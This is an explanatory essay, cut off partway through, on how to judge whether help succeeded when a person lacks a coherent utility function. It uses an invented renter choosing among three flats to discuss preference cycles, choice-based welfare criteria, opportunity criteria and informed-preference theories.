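# Judging whether help succeeded when a person has no coherent utility function

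## Why help is hard to judge without a coherent utility function

People usually judge a helper, such as an estate agent, a social worker or an AI assistant, by how much better off the helped person ends up. Economists and decision theorists make this precise with a utility function, a single numerical scale that ranks all of a person's options the same way in every context and at every time. Help is good to the extent that it moves the person up the scale. But for some people and some decisions no such scale exists, because the person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or has preferences that depend on how a question is worded or that change within the week. Help can still go well or badly for such a person, so we need a different success criterion, the rule for judging afterwards whether the help succeeded.

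### What the usual score takes for granted

To prefer x to y is to rank x above y as the thing to have. A utility function u gives every option a number, with u(x) greater than u(y) exactly when the person prefers x to y. Scoring help is then a subtraction:

value of the help = u(outcome with the help) − u(outcome without it)

A positive result means the help succeeded. The size of the result means nothing if the utility numbers only rank outcomes. Measuring size requires a scale with meaningful distances between numbers, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to derive one from a person's preferences among gambles.

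A utility function can represent a person's preferences only if they meet four conditions. They must be transitive, meaning that if the person prefers x to y and y to z, they also prefer x to z. They must be complete, meaning that for every pair of options the person either prefers one or is indifferent. They must not depend on context, such as the wording of a question. And they must stay the same long enough to apply to both of the utilities being subtracted. Preferences that meet all four conditions are coherent. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that work on making AI systems act on people's values has mostly taken these conditions for granted. On the dominant view, an AI system is aligned with a person when it acts to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible, but it is unclear what this means when the preferences change or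 conflict across contexts.

Tversky (1969) pointed out in *Intransitivity of Preferences* that no utility scale can exist unless preferences are transitive, and that for a finite set of options, transitivity is also enough to guarantee one. If u(A) is greater than u(B) and u(B) is greater than u(C), then u(C) cannot be greater than u(A). So if a person has a preference cycle, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three utilities can represent those preferences.

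Suppose Dana must choose among three flats. A is cheap, B is near work and C is large. In repeated pairwise choices, Dana takes A over B 80% of the time, B over C 70%, and C over A 60%. Dana has a reservation on C, and a helper swaps it for B, then B for A, then A for C. Dana usually prefers the new flat in each swap, yet ends up back with C. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) describe a "money pump", in which somebody charges a small fee for every such swap and repeats the cycle indefinitely. Most theorists conclude from it that cycles are irrational. Even if they are, Dana still needs a flat, and we can't judge a helper's work by subtracting Dana's utility before the help from Dana's utility after it.

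### How often preferences fail to cohere

Preferences between gambles are a well-known case where context-independence fails. Many people choose a bet with a high chance of a modest prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but when asked to price each bet, many of the same people price the long shot higher. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this preference reversal in 1971. If one helper infers Dana's utilities from her choices and another infers them from the prices she sets, one could count the same swap as a gain and the other as a loss.

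Cycles are harder to establish. Tversky set out to produce them, starting from a rule that sounds sensible. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are imprecise, so if two applicants are within three IQ points of each other, the employer takes the more experienced one. Suppose there are three applicants, each scoring two points higher than the one before but having less experience. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third because of their experience, but prefers the third to the first because their scores differ by four points.

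Tversky built five gambles for the experiment, running from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00. From each gamble to the next, the prize fell by 25 cents and the chance of winning rose by 1 in 24, which raised the expected value from $1.46 to $1.83 over the whole range. Spinner discs showed the probabilities without figures, so small differences in odds were harder to see than small differences in money. Of the 18 Harvard undergraduates who came to a preliminary session, eight showed the predicted pattern and went on to five weekly sessions, in which each faced every pair 20 times. The majority choices of six of the eight formed a cycle, five of them significantly so by Tversky's test. One student chose the higher prize in 75% to 85% of the choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15% of the time. In a second experiment,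 on college applicants, none of the 15 students in the test session realised that their preferences were intransitive, and one said on seeing the record, "I must have made a mistake somewhere."

Tversky had picked people likely to show cycles and options likely to provoke them, so the experiments don't show how common cycles are. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober later raised a deeper objection in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). They describe a doctoral student, Jim, whose adviser chooses where they meet. Two times in three, she picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center. She teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place. Her ranking is transitive on each day, and the cycle appears only when her choices are added up across days.

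So majorities are the wrong test. Regenwetter and colleagues instead use a mixture model, in which a person always holds some transitive ranking but not always the same one. The model is testable because any one ranking of three options agrees with at most two of the three links in a cycle, so under any mixture the three choice rates around the cycle add up to at most 2. (This is equivalent to the usual triangle inequality, P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.) Jim's adviser scores exactly 2 and passes, while Dana scores 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.1 and fails. The illustration stipulates that these rates are exact, so no mixture of rankings can produce Dana's, and she must be in a truly cyclic state of mind at least a tenth of the time. A real experimenter with 20 independent trials per pair would have a standard error of about 0.17 on that sum, and could not tell Dana from Jim's adviser.

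Real data mostly look like the adviser's. Regenwetter and colleagues report that an earlier reanalysis, with corrected statistics, left only one of Tversky's violations significant. In their own review of 107 data sets from studies that compared choices across participants, 12 broke the limit and only four did so significantly, about as many as expected by chance. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, contested their method, which treats each choice as a fresh random draw from the mixture. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found many individuals with predictable circular majorities, but Jim's adviser also produced circular majorities without any cycle. Butler and Pogrebna's experiments on a different set of gambles are more relevant. According to *Contextuality in Collective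 Intelligence*, they concluded that the cycles they saw came from intransitive preferences and not from noise. Cycles like Dana's are therefore probably real, but uncommon outside situations that tend to produce them.

The usual score can be hard to apply even when a person's preferences have no cycle. Jim's adviser has no cycle, but she still has no single ranking of the three meeting places. Someone who knew her timetable could write a utility function over distances, but a helper often doesn't know the timetable, and many people may not have one.

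The evidence for plain instability in people's preferences is stronger. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 2026), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient was described by eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. The analysis covered the 404 of 1,410 recruits who passed the attention checks and finished at least three of the five sessions, which were spread over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled to keep people from recognising them. On average, people changed their answer to the same comparison about 6–20% of the time. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured one patient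 and least consistent when the features were more evenly split.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain all of this instability. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and a person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). For the 153 participants who were unstable in both their answers and their models, a predictor trained on the person's own choices erred 16 percentage points more often than for the 147 who were stable in both. In three of four tests, its errors for the unstable group also grew with time since training. None of this demonstrates a preference cycle, and views on which stranger should get a kidney may shift more easily than views on one's own rent. But drift over days is enough to make it unreliable to subtract a value measured on one day from a value measured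 on another. The choices also could not show why a person had changed, since someone who starts to ignore half the features may have worked out what matters or may be tired.

### Why better inference does not uncover a hidden function

Even if a person has a utility function obscured by fatigue and bias, better statistics cannot recover it from behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains every bias and mistake. An observer sees only the actions. Even if the observer knew what the person would do in every possible situation, every reward function would fit that behaviour when paired with some planner. This is because a planner can be defined to produce that behaviour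 whatever the reward.

Dana chooses C over A 60% of the time. Dana may want space but sometimes be put off by the rent, or may want to save money but have a weakness for large rooms. Dana may even hate large flats and be reliably bad at avoiding them. Each explanation, with its details filled in, predicts every choice Dana will ever make, so watching more choices will not show which is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor does not rule out the third story, far-fetched as it sounds. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes planner and reward together. If we reverse the reward and give the person a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever the reward favours, the two reversals cancel and the behaviour stays the same. The program is hardly any longer. Some of the simplest planner-reward pairs are absurd. In one,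 the person wants nothing, so no help could do any good. In another, the person wants whatever they already do, so any help that led them to act differently would count as harm.

The argument has weak points. What counts as simple depends on the programming language, and the claim that any sensible account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture with qualitative support, though the reversal holds without it. Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree, because they share normative assumptions: beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as an error, which nobody could have learned from behaviour alone. A helper can use such assumptions too, but the verdict on the help then depends partly on them. The problem may be harder in Dana's case, because the theorem assumes that there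 is a reward function to find and she may not have one.

Replacing inconsistent preferences with a utility function can lose information needed to judge help. A contributor to *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, an online discussion among AI safety researchers, suggests that this may be no great loss, since nobody can fully satisfy inconsistent preferences anyway. But if Dana faced each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise choices into scores, gives A the highest score and B and C equal scores. The scores lose Dana's 70% lean towards B over C. Worse, they imply that Dana takes A over C 60% of the time, when Dana actually takes C over A 60% of the time. Another defensible method, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices, gives A, then B, then C. The two methods agree on the best flat but disagree about whether moving Dana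 from C to B would help.

### What a helper can do, and how to judge it

When a helper has no utility function to serve, what it does instead is its fallback strategy. It can ask the person, for example by questioning Dana about rent, commuting and space, then picking a flat based on the answers. It can follow what the person enjoys, for example by arranging a trial weekend in each flat and steering Dana towards the one where Dana felt best during the stay. Or it can defer to the person's own choice by laying out the three flats, leaving the decision to Dana and handling the paperwork.

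These are all strategies for deciding what the helper should do, not criteria for judging the result. The two are easy to confuse because the same information can be used for both. If the helper rents whichever flat Dana names, and then counts it a success that Dana got that flat, the verdict was settled before anyone moved in. Later in the same online discussion, the contributor who suggested the approximation says they are not fully convinced by it. They propose assuming very little about people, only that they can answer questions but may not give the same answer to the same question twice. This is a starting point for a strategy, but the contributor adds that it is not enough, because one still needs a criterion for what it means to be aligned with such a person.

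Help could instead be judged by what Dana chooses, what Dana would choose with better information, how life in the flat feels, how Dana rates the service, or whether Dana later endorses or regrets the help. To replace the subtraction, any of these measures would have to meet four demands.

A definition of successful help must not assume a utility function, even implicitly. The question "Did Dana get the flat that is really best for Dana?" fails this requirement because "best" assumes a ranking that Dana doesn't have. Someone must also be able to measure success in a real case and in reasonable time.

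A measure of help must resist gaming, which means raising the score without making the help better, whether or not anyone intends it. An agent who shows Dana two damp basements before flat C may well raise her satisfaction with C, though the flat is no better. Without a utility function, there is no single scale that would reveal this, so the practical sign of gaming is that one measure rises while the others stay the same or fall.

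Finally, the criterion must compare the result with what would have happened otherwise. If Dana would have rented B without help, the helper deserves no credit for a pleasant year there. This requirement is in tension with the demand for measurement, since nobody observes the year that did not happen. When many people receive the same help, a comparison group can stand in for it, but for Dana alone, somebody has to estimate what would have happened. Even when the estimate is right, a cycle in Dana's preferences makes the comparison misleading. Going by Dana's usual choices, flat A is a success if Dana would otherwise have had B and a failure if Dana would otherwise have had C, and B and C likewise each beat one alternative and lose to the other.

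## What a person's own choices can establish

One way to handle Dana's cycle is to rely only on choices that a person never reverses. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) used this idea in *Beyond Revealed Preference* to build a criterion for judging economic policies.

Bernheim and Rangel take guidance from a person's choices themselves, whereas economists usually treat choices as evidence of something behind them, such as a utility function. Their approach therefore works whether or not a utility function exists. By their definition, a person unambiguously chooses x over y if they never choose y when x is available. This must hold for every menu that includes both options, and in every circumstance that might sway the choice without changing the options, such as the time of day or which option is the default. By this standard, help succeeds if the person unambiguously chooses its result over what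 they would otherwise have had, and fails if they unambiguously choose the reverse.

### Why the relation cannot cycle

Suppose x₁ beats x₂, x₂ beats x₃, and so on up to xₙ, which beats x₁, and suppose all n options are on one menu. The person can't choose x₁, because xₙ is available, and can't choose x₂, because x₁ is available. The same goes for every other option, so the person chooses nothing. But Bernheim and Rangel assume that people choose something from every menu, so there can be no such cycle. (If the person may walk away, walking away is itself an option and belongs on the menu.) The proof also requires the menu of all n options to be among the choice situations that count, and Bernheim and Rangel assume that every finite menu is.

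Suppose Sam is looking at the same three flats as Dana but always makes the same choice from the same options. Offered two flats, he takes A over B, B over C, and C over A. Offered all three, he takes A.

Sam never takes B when A is available, so A beats B. He never takes C when B is available, so B beats C. Neither A nor C beats the other, because Sam takes C from the pair and A from the full set. A is therefore the only undominated flat (one that no other flat beats), even though Sam's choices from pairs form a cycle.

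This result depends on the menu of three. Without it, C would also beat A, and every flat would lose to some other flat. So an experimenter who offers only pairs, as Tversky did, can't rely on the proof.

Helping Sam move from C to B counts as a success, and so does helping him move from B to A, but moving him straight from C to A gets no verdict, so the relation is not transitive. It still stops the money pump, because the swap from A back to C doesn't count as an improvement and no chain of improvements can lead back to where it started.

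### Why it gives no verdict on Dana

Dana chooses flat B over flat A 20% of the time, C over B 30% of the time, and A over C 40% of the time. One flat beats another only if she never chooses the second over the first. Even one such choice rules this out, so none of the three flats beats any other. By this test, a helper who finds her any of them has neither succeeded nor failed.

Bernheim and Rangel see two problems with following what a person ordinarily chooses and ignoring the exceptions. It is unclear what to count, since anyone can split one circumstance into many slightly different ones. And the rare circumstance may be the one in which the person chooses best, for example the only time somebody explained the options properly. Dana's case has a further problem, because her majority choices cycle. Following only majorities of at least 65% would drop the link from C to A and give the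 same verdicts as for Sam, but the only reason to pick 65% is that it happens to break this cycle.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other criterion that never overrules a choice gives fewer verdicts than theirs. To reach more verdicts about Dana, a judge must be willing to call a flat she chose worse than one she turned down.

The criterion is more useful when the options are further apart. Suppose Dana lives in a damp basement flat, which she would never choose if A, B or C were available. All three are better than the basement, so a helper who moves her into any of them has succeeded. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, gives a similar example with money. If the least that someone would accept for an object varies from $3 to $5 depending on how the question is put, then owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to them.

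Measuring any of this is harder than defining it, because the definition concerns what Dana would choose across many menus and circumstances, and she will rent only one flat. With only that choice on record, she has never chosen another flat when this one was available, so a careless judge would conclude that it ranks above every other flat she saw. Somebody has to fill in the missing choices by experiment or prediction, and Bernheim accepts survey answers and other evidence for doing so.

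### Leaving out mistaken choices

If a person's choice from a menu counts, no other option on that menu can be judged better for them. Overriding Dana's choice could then never count as helping her, so the criterion favours helpers who defer. Bernheim and Rangel allow for other kinds of help by excluding choices in which the person misperceived the available options. Their standard example is an American visitor to London who looks left, sees no traffic and steps in front of a bus. The choice to step out doesn't show that the visitor wanted to be hit.

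Bernheim counts a choice as a mistake if it meets two conditions. The person must have understood the options in a way that conflicts with the information available to them, and without the misunderstanding they would have chosen another of the available options. Suppose Dana takes C over A because she thinks the rent includes heating, although the lease in her hand excludes it. Her choice was a mistake if she would take A after reading the lease properly, but not if she would still take C. This definition avoids the circularity of defining a mistake as a choice against the person's true preferences, then learning those preferences from the choices that were not mistakes.

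Bernheim, Ambuehl and Lusardi used this approach to judge a course on compound interest. Participants priced pairs of investments that were worth the same but were described differently. For example, one might be $10 growing at 6% a day for 15 days, and the other $24 paid in 15 days. If someone would pay less for the first and also fails a test on compound interest, there are grounds for leaving out their choices about the first investment and keeping those about the second. The gap between the two prices is the most they can lose by misjudging the first.

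The course improved people's understanding, so anyone judging it by test scores would have called it a success. People also reported using what they had learned, and their prices for the complicated investments moved in the right direction. But welfare did not improve overall, because people were responding to the motivational parts of the course and adjusted their prices indiscriminately.

Discarding choices can add a verdict but never remove one. If we discard Sam's choice of C from the pair A and C, then A beats C, and moving him from C to A becomes a success. If we instead discard his choice from all three flats, on the grounds that pairs are easier to judge, the cycle comes back. The verdict can therefore depend heavily on who decides which choices were mistakes, and on what evidence.

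That evidence is often disputed. The economists Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft found that shoppers bought less when price tags included sales tax than when the till added it. They treated the purchases made without the tax on the tag as mistakes. Bernheim objects that shoppers in their own survey knew about the tax. Perhaps the new tags just made people think about handing money to the government, which changed how they weighed the purchase. In that case both sets of choices count, and the criterion can't rank buying above not buying where they conflict.

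### The dispute over an inner rational agent

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to a general practice they call preference purification. An economist who does this treats inconsistent choices as errors and tries to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. Their best-known target is Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's work on nudges, which are changes in how options are presented that steer people without taking any option away. Thaler and Sunstein want to make people better off by their own judgement, which they take to be what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

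According to Infante and colleagues, this assumes that inside each person there is a rational agent with coherent preferences, trapped in a faulty psychological shell. Nobody has explained how such an agent would arrive at coherent preferences. Their example is Joe, who is choosing between cream cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is Joe with the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer and the self-control of Gandhi. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him, but those facts may not settle how much health a given pleasure is worth. If they don't, and he still feels drawn to the more prominent item, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it, so his choices could depend on the display just as Joe's do.

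Real choices raise the same difficulty. Infante and colleagues cite an experiment in which students given a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12 when asked to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. We can explain the gap by saying that people weigh losses more heavily than gains, but this doesn't tell us which price is wrong. Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear, such as paying more for energy when another supplier sells exactly the same thing for less. In that case price ranks the options whatever the customer thinks, but there is no such ranking for mugs or for Dana's flats.

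Infante and colleagues place Bernheim and Rangel's approach close to purification, since it discards suspect choices and then ranks only the pairs on which the remaining choices agree. Bernheim's later version fits that description less well. He now calls true preferences a fiction. He thinks people weigh the aspects of their experience only when they have to choose or answer a question, and that the weights may change with the context. He defers to their judgements about what they want for its own sake, and to their judgements about how to get it when they understand the consequences. If those judgements conflict, he accepts that some comparisons will have no answer.

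In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2021) uses this revision to defend the choice-based approach. A customer may want snacks that are healthy, tasty and cheap, but have no settled view of how much each of these matters. Her choices can then conflict even though each reflects an acceptable way of weighing her desires. If she never takes liquorice, wherever it is on the counter, that suggests liquorice serves her desires worse than the snacks she picks, however she weighs them. The argument treats consistent choices as a sign that the comparison wasn't close, and doesn't require an inner agent with a complete ranking.

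I find no gap in this reply as far as the basic relation goes, and it also makes sense of Dana.

Dana's desires for a low rent, a short commute and more space may not settle which flat is best. Excluding mistakes is harder to defend, and Thoma concedes that it permits "means paternalism", in which others override how people pursue their ends but not the ends themselves. She asks why we should defer to people who are wrong about what is good for them but not to people who are wrong about how to get what they want. It can also be hard to tell means from ends. Dana may want a short commute for its own sake or because she wants free evenings, and only in the second case could she be wrong about whether it gets her what she wants.

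### Judging help by the options it leaves open

Sugden's opportunity criterion, as Thoma describes it, ranks sets of options instead of individual flats. A person's position improves whenever they gain options and lose none. If Dana could have had B or C, and a helper adds A, the help has succeeded by this standard whichever flat she takes. The judge doesn't have to work out her preferences or decide which of her choices were mistakes. Comparing the result with what would have happened without help is also easier, because the judge needs to know only which flats would have been open to her, not which one she would have rented.

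This reflects a different view of whom the economist is advising. Infante and colleagues suggest that economists address citizens directly, instead of a planner who acts for them. People who know their choices depend on context may still want others to respect those choices.

The criterion often doesn't determine whether help succeeded. If the helper finds A but someone else rents C in the meantime, Dana has gained one option and lost another, so neither her old set of options nor her new one contains the other. If a helper questions Dana carefully and then signs a lease for her, her options are reduced to one, so the help can't count as a success under this criterion, however well the flat suits her.

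Worthless options are also a problem. Adding the damp basement expands Dana's list just as adding A does, so both additions count as successes. We could ignore any new option that Bernheim and Rangel's relation ranks below something already on the list. This would remove the basement and keep the flats that Dana sometimes chooses, but it would also bring back the disagreement over which choices to leave out.

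The opportunity criterion also doesn't account for how difficult or unpleasant choosing can be. Bernheim and Rangel describe a shopper, loosely based on a real experiment, who takes strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour but buys nothing when there are thirty. The opportunity criterion counts the larger selection as an improvement. Their own relation doesn't rank strawberry jam against nothing, since the shopper has chosen each when the other was available. Bernheim gives the example of a dieter who gets irritated at having to turn down tempting dishes. A helper could do the shopper or the dieter some good by removing options, but the opportunity criterion would count that as a loss.

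### Steering by menus, defaults and the order of offers

A person whose choices cycle is easy to steer. An agent who wants Sam to rent C can hide B, and Sam will take C over A. An agent who wants him to rent B can hide A, and Sam will take B over C. Either way, Sam makes his own choice and prefers the flat he takes to the other one he is shown. This trick does fail the opportunity criterion, because hiding a flat removes one of Sam's options.

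It doesn't catch a change in the order of offers. Suppose an agent offers Dana two flats and then offers her the one she picked against the third. She can still end up with any of the three. If her usual rates apply independently at each step, the invented figures from earlier give these chances:

| Flat held back until last | Dana ends with A | Dana ends with B | Dana ends with C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
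| A | 68% | 14% | 18% |
| B | 32% | 50% | 18% |
| C | 32% | 14% | 54% |

Holding C back triples its chances, from 18% to 54%. This is partly because the last flat has to win only once. The rest of the gain comes from Dana's cycle, since A is the flat most likely to win the first round and she usually gives up A for C.

Defaults can have a similar effect. The mug experiment suggests that if an agent lets Dana move into C provisionally, she may want more to give it up than she would have paid to get it. The order of the options matters too. Bernheim cites studies in which voters tended to pick the candidates at the top of the ballot.

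An agent can use the same methods to hide a failure. The basement counts as worse than A only if Dana never takes it when A is available. If the agent gets her to take it even once, by making it the default or putting it at the top of a long list, moving her there no longer counts as a failure. A judge could exclude that choice, but would need evidence that she had misunderstood her options. Eye-tracking might show that she never read to the end of the list. But if the default merely made the basement feel like hers, she may have understood all her options, and then the choice counts.

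With Sam, the agent doesn't even need to influence a choice to be judged successful. Moving him directly from C to A can't be judged a success or a failure, but if the agent puts him in B for a night on the way, the same move counts as two successes.

One check on steering is to ask what the person would choose after neutral advice. Bernheim imagines Norman, who knows little about finance and would save nothing for retirement if left alone. Advertisements showing happy pensioners on cruise ships would get him to save 10% of his income, although they would teach him nothing. If an adviser explained the consequences without recommending anything, he would save 8%, and he would choose saving 10% over saving nothing. On that evidence, the advertisements help him. But this conclusion depends on what Norman would choose once he understood his options, which somebody would have to estimate in most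 real cases.

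## What the person would choose if informed

Norman's choice after neutral advice can serve as a criterion for success. By this criterion, help succeeds if it gives people what they would choose if they had the relevant information and time to think. Informed-choice agreement is how closely an outcome matches that choice.

Suppose flat C is above a bar that closes at three in the morning. Dana saw the flat at noon, the agent didn't mention the bar, and she took C over A. She would have taken A if she had known about the bar. Bernheim's rule for leaving out mistaken choices doesn't apply, because she didn't misread any information available to her. But informed-choice agreement counts her move to C as a failure.

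Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, describes a thirsty man who stops wanting a drink when he learns that it is poison, and a spectator who stops wanting to see a man hanged when he learns that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. Ignorance can also hide a benefit, as Sobel (2009) points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization*: someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it and still be better off eating it.

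### From full information to an adviser

Philosophers developed this idea as an account of what is good for a person, long before anyone used it to judge help. In 1874, Henry Sidgwick considered a version in which a person's good is what they would desire now if they accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to them. Richard Brandt later turned the idea into a psychological procedure. According to Velleman (1988), Brandt asks what people would want after repeatedly and vividly thinking through all the available relevant information.

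But a fully informed person has different needs from an ignorant one. An online essay co-written by crazy88 gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. It would be good for her to look up the times, but her fully informed self already knows them and doesn't want to look. Peter Railton's 1986 version avoids this problem by asking what the informed self would want the actual self to want. An informed Dana has no use for a trial night in flat C, but she might well want the actual Dana to spend one there.

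The philosopher David Enoch asks why the informed self's wishes should count at all. We check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, there would be no reason to fix the watch. Likewise, Enoch argues, correcting people's desires makes sense only if there is already a fact about what is good for them, which the corrected desires track. If he is right, anyone judging help to Dana has a problem, because the criterion would depend on the ranking it was supposed to replace.

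Sobel replies that there is a prior fact to get right, but it is about the option rather than its value. If Dana wants C because she imagines it quiet, then in a sense she doesn't want C as it is. How loud the bar is at two in the morning doesn't depend on how she ranks the flats. I think this answers Enoch for a case like Dana's. But Sobel's facts include what living with an option would feel like, and an information sheet can't fully convey that.

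### Why nobody could be fully informed

Velleman objects that the outcome of Brandt's procedure depends on how the facts are presented. Dana could read the bar's noise level in decibels, listen to a recording, or talk to a tenant who hasn't slept properly since March. All three could be accurate, yet the recording might put her off C when the decibel figure would not. Telling her to consider the facts vividly doesn't settle which vivid presentation to use.

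The order of experiences raises a similar difficulty. Sobel describes finding out which ice cream a person likes best by cleansing the palate between flavours, keeping the taster equally hungry, and varying the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't spoil the same flavour every time. This works because the taster can start afresh with each spoonful, but many experiences don't allow that. Nobody can compare all their possible first kisses, because after one kiss a person can no longer experience another as someone who has never kissed anybody.

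Sobel had earlier called the whole approach unworkable in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). He considered letting the idealised person live each possible life, with amnesia after each so that it doesn't affect their experience of the next, and then restoring all the memories at the end. But remembering a life alongside hundreds of others may be very different from living it. The process might also drive the person mad. And someone who has known far better lives might judge the actual person's life not worth living, much as we might judge our own after severe brain damage. Sobel thinks our limitations "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" (quoted in Murphy 1999). By 2009 he had not answered all these objections, but he still considered informed-desire accounts the most plausible available.

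Connie Rosati objects in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that even if such an adviser could exist, the actual person might have no reason to listen. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, gives the example of a person who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how that feels to them, but she herself may lack it. The adviser's wish that she be kinder may then not matter to her, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie because an imaginary self who loves chocolate wants them to.

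Rosati also doubts that one adviser could compare very different lives, such as a religious and a secular one. As Norlin describes her argument, an adviser adaptable enough to appreciate both fully would have no settled personality with which to prefer either. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible.

These objections are much weaker for choices between flats than for choices between whole lives. Dana can understand a rent bill or a noisy street without becoming a different person, whereas some choices do change the person who makes them. But Velleman's objection still applies to rent, because a helper can quote the difference in rent between A and C by the day or by the year, and Dana may react differently to the same amount.

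### Adding only the facts that matter

The obvious reply is to require that the person have less information. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts in which the person knows everything about the options. If "full information" meant everything the person is capable of knowing, Rosati might accept it. Other philosophers had already required less. According to Sobel, Bernard Williams required only that the person hold no false beliefs, and David Lewis only that they imagine the options accurately.

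Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues for a similar limit within Railton's account. An informed self can't want the actual self to have a desire that it would be irrational for the actual self to have. So what the informed self can reasonably want for the person is limited by what it could reliably convey to them. This removes much of Rosati's worry that the informed self would be a stranger. If no explanation could get Dana to see the appeal of living above a bar, the fact that some transformed Dana would love it doesn't count.

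The strongest recent defence is Fumagalli's *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025). He defends the use of informed preferences, which people can form from accurate information and careful judgement, but gives up ideal preferences, the kind that Thaler and Sunstein appeal to. How much a person needs to know can vary with the person and the choice. Dana might need to know the rent, the heating bill, the journey time and the noise at night, but not the chemistry of the paint.

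Somebody still has to decide which facts go on the list. Including every fact that would change Dana's choice would let in too much. Suppose the last tenant of A died in the bedroom. Dana might refuse A on hearing this, and people will disagree about whether she would then be better informed or merely upset. Fumagalli reports Ben McQuillin and Robert Sugden's view that "complete information" is inescapably normative. He accepts that judgements about welfare need evaluative assumptions, and replies that this comes from the notion of welfare itself. That is a fair defence of the theory, but two careful judges with different lists can still reach opposite verdicts on whether a helper succeeded.

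### Why an informed person can still have a preference cycle

Better information does not have to remove a cycle. Leave the bar aside and suppose that Dana knows these invented facts, and that nothing else separates the flats:

| Flat | Monthly rent | Commute | Floor area |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | $900 | 50 minutes | 55 m² |
| B | $1,000 | 15 minutes | 45 m² |
| C | $1,150 | 35 minutes | 75 m² |

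Dana is choosing among three flats, and between any two she prefers the one that is better on two of rent, space and commute. She prefers A to B for its rent and space, B to C for its rent and commute, and C to A for its commute and space. She already has accurate figures for all three, so more precise measurements wouldn't change her preferences. Whichever flat a helper finds her, she would swap it for one of the others.

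Fumagalli treats information and consistency as separate conditions, so on his account knowing the facts isn't enough. He cites experiments by Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck in which people were willing to revise intransitive choices once they noticed the intransitivity. Dana might do the same, but we couldn't tell from that which flat she should have, because she can break her cycle in three places. If she gives up her preference for C over A, A ranks first; if she gives up A over B, B ranks first; and if she gives up B over C, C ranks first.

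Fumagalli also argues that economists can still work out a person's informed preferences from her transitive choices when a few of her other choices are intransitive. That is right for a renter who compares 20 flats and whose choices form a cycle only among three bad ones, because the cycle doesn't affect which flat she likes best. But all three of Dana's choices belong to the cycle, so she has no transitive choices from which to infer her informed preferences.

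Informed selves can also disagree with each other. Sobel objected that a person's outlook changes over time, so each stage of life has a different informed self, and there is no obvious way to combine their advice. crazy88 and a co-author discuss a remedy, inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which several simulated informed versions of the person vote and trade as a parliament. They propose it as a way for an AI system to estimate what someone values, not as a definition of value, so some errors are acceptable.

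Voting alone would not help Dana. Suppose one informed Dana cares only about rent, another only about the commute and a third only about space. Two of the three vote for A over B, two for B over C, and two for C over A, which is the same cycle. Trading might produce a winner, but the winner would depend on the rules for trading. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism*, an online discussion of Sobel's argument, concludes more modestly that if some informed versions of a person recommend one life and some another, the two lives are incomparable. For Dana, this means accepting that informed-choice agreement sometimes has no single answer.

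### Three ways to measure it

A judge must estimate the informed choice from the choices people actually make. Sunstein (2020) suggests in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* looking at choices by people who are well informed, who attend to all the relevant features, and who choose actively rather than by inertia. Researchers have approached this in three ways, illustrated below with invented figures.

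One way to estimate what people would choose if informed is to inform some of them at random and compare their choices with everyone else's. The economists Hunt Allcott and Dmitry Taubinsky studied light bulb purchases this way. Suppose a housing agency offers 200 renters a choice between A and C, and gives a random 100 of them a sheet on heating bills and noise. C is the choice of 60 renters who didn't get the sheet and 45 who did. Because the agency assigned the sheets at random, it can attribute the 15-point drop to the sheet, give or take sampling error.

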